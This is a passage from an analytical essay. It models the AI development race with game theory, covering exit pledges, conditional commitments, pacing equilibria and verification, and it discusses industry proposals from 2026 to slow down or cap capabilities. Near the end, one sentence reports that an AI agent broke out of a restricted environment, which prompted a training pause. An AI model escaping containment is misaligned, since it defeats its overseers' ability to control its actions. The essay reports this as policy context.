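If A and B in the two-stage race each promise to stop and help if the other reaches the trigger point first, the winner of the first stage collects the whole 100 and the loser gets a. Each side's stake is 100 − a, and each spends a quarter of that before the trigger. With a = 0, each spends 25 before the trigger and nothing after it, compared with 12.5 before and 18.75 after when neither has made a promise. With a = 20, each spends 20 before the trigger.

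With mutual pledges, all the competition takes place before the trigger, because that is when it is decided who gets the prize. When a = 0, each side spends what two equal contestants would spend on a single race for 100. Total effort falls from 62.5 to 50, or to 40 when a = 20. Total effort is slightly higher than with one pledge because evenly matched contestants compete harder than unequal ones.

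In the earlier timing example, where the winner has to pay to finish alone, competition lasts four years on average without pledges. With two pledges, it lasts 1.2 years if a = 0 and 1.6 years if a = 20. If the loser's team then joins the winner's, the technology arrives after about 2.6 or 3.0 years, respectively, instead of four. Accepting an earlier arrival for a shorter competition is worthwhile if haste is most dangerous near the end, but not if safety research mainly needs more calendar time.

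Both companies must also agree about who is ahead. Suppose one is ahead and each judges the lead for itself, with errors that are independent, unbiased and typically as large as the lead. Then both carry on 13% of the time, and both stop 13% of the time, which would leave nobody to assist. Using a single judge for both pledges would prevent both outcomes.

### Why a rival might not return the promise

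The table gives expected net gains in the two-stage race.

| | A's gain, a = 0 | B's gain, a = 0 | A's gain, a = 20 | B's gain, a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pledges | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Only A pledges | 7.9 | 42.9 | 22.8 | 55.0 |
| Both pledge | 25 | 25 | 40 | 40 |

With a = 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do better if both pledge than if neither does, but each does better by not pledging, whatever the other does. With a = 20, each side would prefer that the other pledge. A gains by pledging even if B doesn't, but B then has no reason to follow, since pledging too would reduce its gain from 55 to 40.

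A third contestant makes holding out even more attractive. In this example, all three start even, the first to reach the trigger becomes three times as effective as each of the others, and a = 0. Any contestant who has pledged stops if another reaches the trigger first, and their help adds nothing.

| Number who pledge | Each pledger's net gain | Each non-pledger's net gain | Combined effort before the trigger | Expected total effort |
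|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5 | 32.7 | 77.6 |
| One | 5.4 | 10.1 | 34.5 | 74.4 |
| Two | 3.0 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 60.6 |
| Three | 11.1 | – | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A single pledge hardly changes this race. It adds less than two units of effort before the trigger, compared with about ten in the two-contestant race, and saves about three units overall. When A and B both pledge, the race changes a good deal, mostly to the benefit of C, which hasn't pledged. C can now win the entire prize by reaching the trigger first, which it does 54% of the time, while A and B are worse off than if neither had pledged.

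A and B could protect themselves by promising to stop only for each other. If C reaches the trigger first, all three keep racing. Under this rule, C reaches the trigger first only 23% of the time, and its expected gain falls from 33.4 to 8.7. A and B can each expect 8.9, more than the 7.5 they would expect without pledges. But expected total effort is 73.5, so most of the saving in effort is lost. A pledger could apply this rule under the Charter's existing terms by refusing to count a rival as "value-aligned" until it has made the same promise.

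### Promises that depend on other promises

Making A's promise depend on B's can solve the prisoner's dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that only commitments that depend on what others do are enough for this; unconditional ones are not. If A promises to stop whatever B does, B can benefit without promising anything, but if A is bound only when B is too, B has to choose between two pledges and none.

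According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Howard studied such promises in 1971, in games where only one player at a time could respond to the other. In Tennenholtz's later approach, players write computer programs that read each other's code before choosing a move.

Conditional promises can easily be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, the problem is instead that the promises would be kept whether both cooperate or both refuse. Two AI companies that each promised to stop if the other did would have this second problem.

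The economists solve the problem by making each promise depend on the other side's promise instead of its action. Their example is a divorcing couple who may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching because the other's lawyer would turn aggressive. In the race with a = 0, the corresponding promise is to be bound by an exit pledge if, and only if, the other company has made the same conditional promise. A company that refuses to make this promise gets 18.75 instead of 25.

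The general theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of choices. In such a game, a suitable set of conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. The players do not need to meet again, and either can decline to commit. Some of these outcomes require a coin toss that neither side controls. With a = 0, for instance, tossing a coin to decide which company alone makes the pledge gives each an expected gain of 25.4, slightly more than if both made it.

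But the theorem assumes that commitments bind, which is a serious problem for an exit pledge. Without a contract, a regulator or some other outside force, no value of a makes B believe both A's promise to stop and its threat to race on if B refuses to pledge. If a is above the 6.25 that a laggard can expect from racing on, A will want to stop when the time comes, so B can believe the promise but not the threat. If a is below 6.25, B can believe only the threat.

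The approach also requires each side to see what the other has committed to, including how it would respond to promises nobody has made. In the shops' case, Kalai and colleagues would have the newspaper check that the advertisements lead to definite prices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), on training AI agents to make such commitments, objects that revealing their commitment strategies or source code may be impractical for agents. A company's published pledge is easy to read, but whether the company can keep it also depends on investors' vetoes, directors' duties and supply contracts, many of them confidential. Two companies could therefore publish identical clauses when only one of them is free to carry its clause out.

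Later work deals with another kind of private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players who know things the others don't, but only for outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds a device that discloses private information only if certain conditions hold. Developers could find out who is ahead in the same way, with each opening its unreleased models to inspection only if the other does too.

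### Slowing down together

Companies could also agree to stay in the race but slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed g, where full racing speed is 1. Both firms are at risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

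In the simplest case, the disaster rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the disaster rate is below this, racing is worth the danger to both, and they won't slow down. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more growth by slowing, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind. If the disaster rate is above (1 − g)α, even that firm would sometimes hold back, so endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

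Between the two limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5) and time measured in years, this range runs from 0.5 to 1 disaster a year. If safety research advances at 0.9 of racing speed, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger.

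A pledge might move the firms from racing to pacing in this middle range by changing what they expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar situation between states, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". In their "Subversion" case, the leader would rather pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. A pledge by the laggard to quit would be especially useful there, since the leader already wants to be careful, but a laggard that sees a chance to overtake has little reason to make one.

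In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can enforce pacing by threatening to race. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. The threat works only if a firm that has slowed down can speed up again, and an exit pledge gives up that ability. Once A has sent its researchers to B, it can't threaten to resume the race if B becomes careless, so it would need to agree on safety conditions with B before helping.

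In the paper's pacing strategy, the leader holds back until the follower catches up, and they then go on together, whereas under an exit pledge the follower stops and the leader keeps its lead. A leader will hold back only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one numerical example, the leader doesn't hold back for a rival that never slows down, because doing so is worth about 1.5% less to it than racing on.

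A firm that races in secret keeps the lead it builds up before deploying its model, so in the middle range pacing can last only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Using the same values, together with the paper's discount rate of 3 a year, the longest delay at which pacing can last is:

| Disaster rate when ahead of safety (per year) | Longest deployment delay |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 month |
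| 0.75 | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |

At a rate of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay. The discount rate is extremely high, so the months illustrate the pattern and are not estimates. The more dangerous the firms think racing is, the more secrecy they can tolerate and still cooperate. When the danger is less extreme, they need someone who can see unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies.

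### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the companies' leaders were openly discussing the need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no laboratory could afford to slow down alone. The single-stage race with three equal contestants shows why. If one contestant halves its effort to 11.1, its expected gain falls from 11.1 to 7.6, while that of each other contestant rises to 16.5. If all three halve their effort, each has an expected gain of 22.2. But a contestant could raise its expected gain to 27.9 by secretly breaking such an agreement, so the others would want a way to check that it was complying.

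In a July statement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also supported the statement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would first get continuing access to each company, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. This promise is much smaller than an exit pledge, but it addresses hidden progress, and a company can keep it without giving up its place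 in the race.

Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let developers take this time without losing their commercial advantage. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. A joint slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits the leader. An exit pledge also benefits the leader, but it disadvantages the company that made it.

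By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was asking for legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He also argues that a leading company can do more to influence others to adopt better practices. On that view, a careful company that quits loses some of its influence over everyone still racing, which lowers *a*.

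On 30 November, OpenAI instead called for limits on superintelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories would fall behind. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

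A shared limit avoids the question of who is ahead. Each company would only have to compare its own system with a threshold, so it could comply without knowing its rivals' progress, although it would still want to know that they were complying. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is closely related to the pretraining loss it published earlier that month. The companies would still have to agree on the threshold, and Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first one should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. An exit pledge also has a vague trigger, but it commits the pledger to a definite sacrifice.

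Joint plans may also run into competition law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust rules might prevent a coordinated, verified pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, also identifies antitrust law as an obstacle. It describes four versions of such a scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor, and a legal duty to stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. A company that makes an exit pledge alone doesn't need an agreement with a competitor, at least until it starts to help one. Conditional pledges by several companies look more like an agreement, so they might need government approval before they take effect.

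A national law could bind a domestic company that refused to join, but not a developer in another country. Amodei's plan leaves foreign developers largely to its last step and keeps export controls on China in place. He thinks verifying any agreement with authoritarian governments would be a serious challenge. Until such an agreement exists, companies that promise to stop for one another have to decide what they would do if a project outside their group reached the trigger first.
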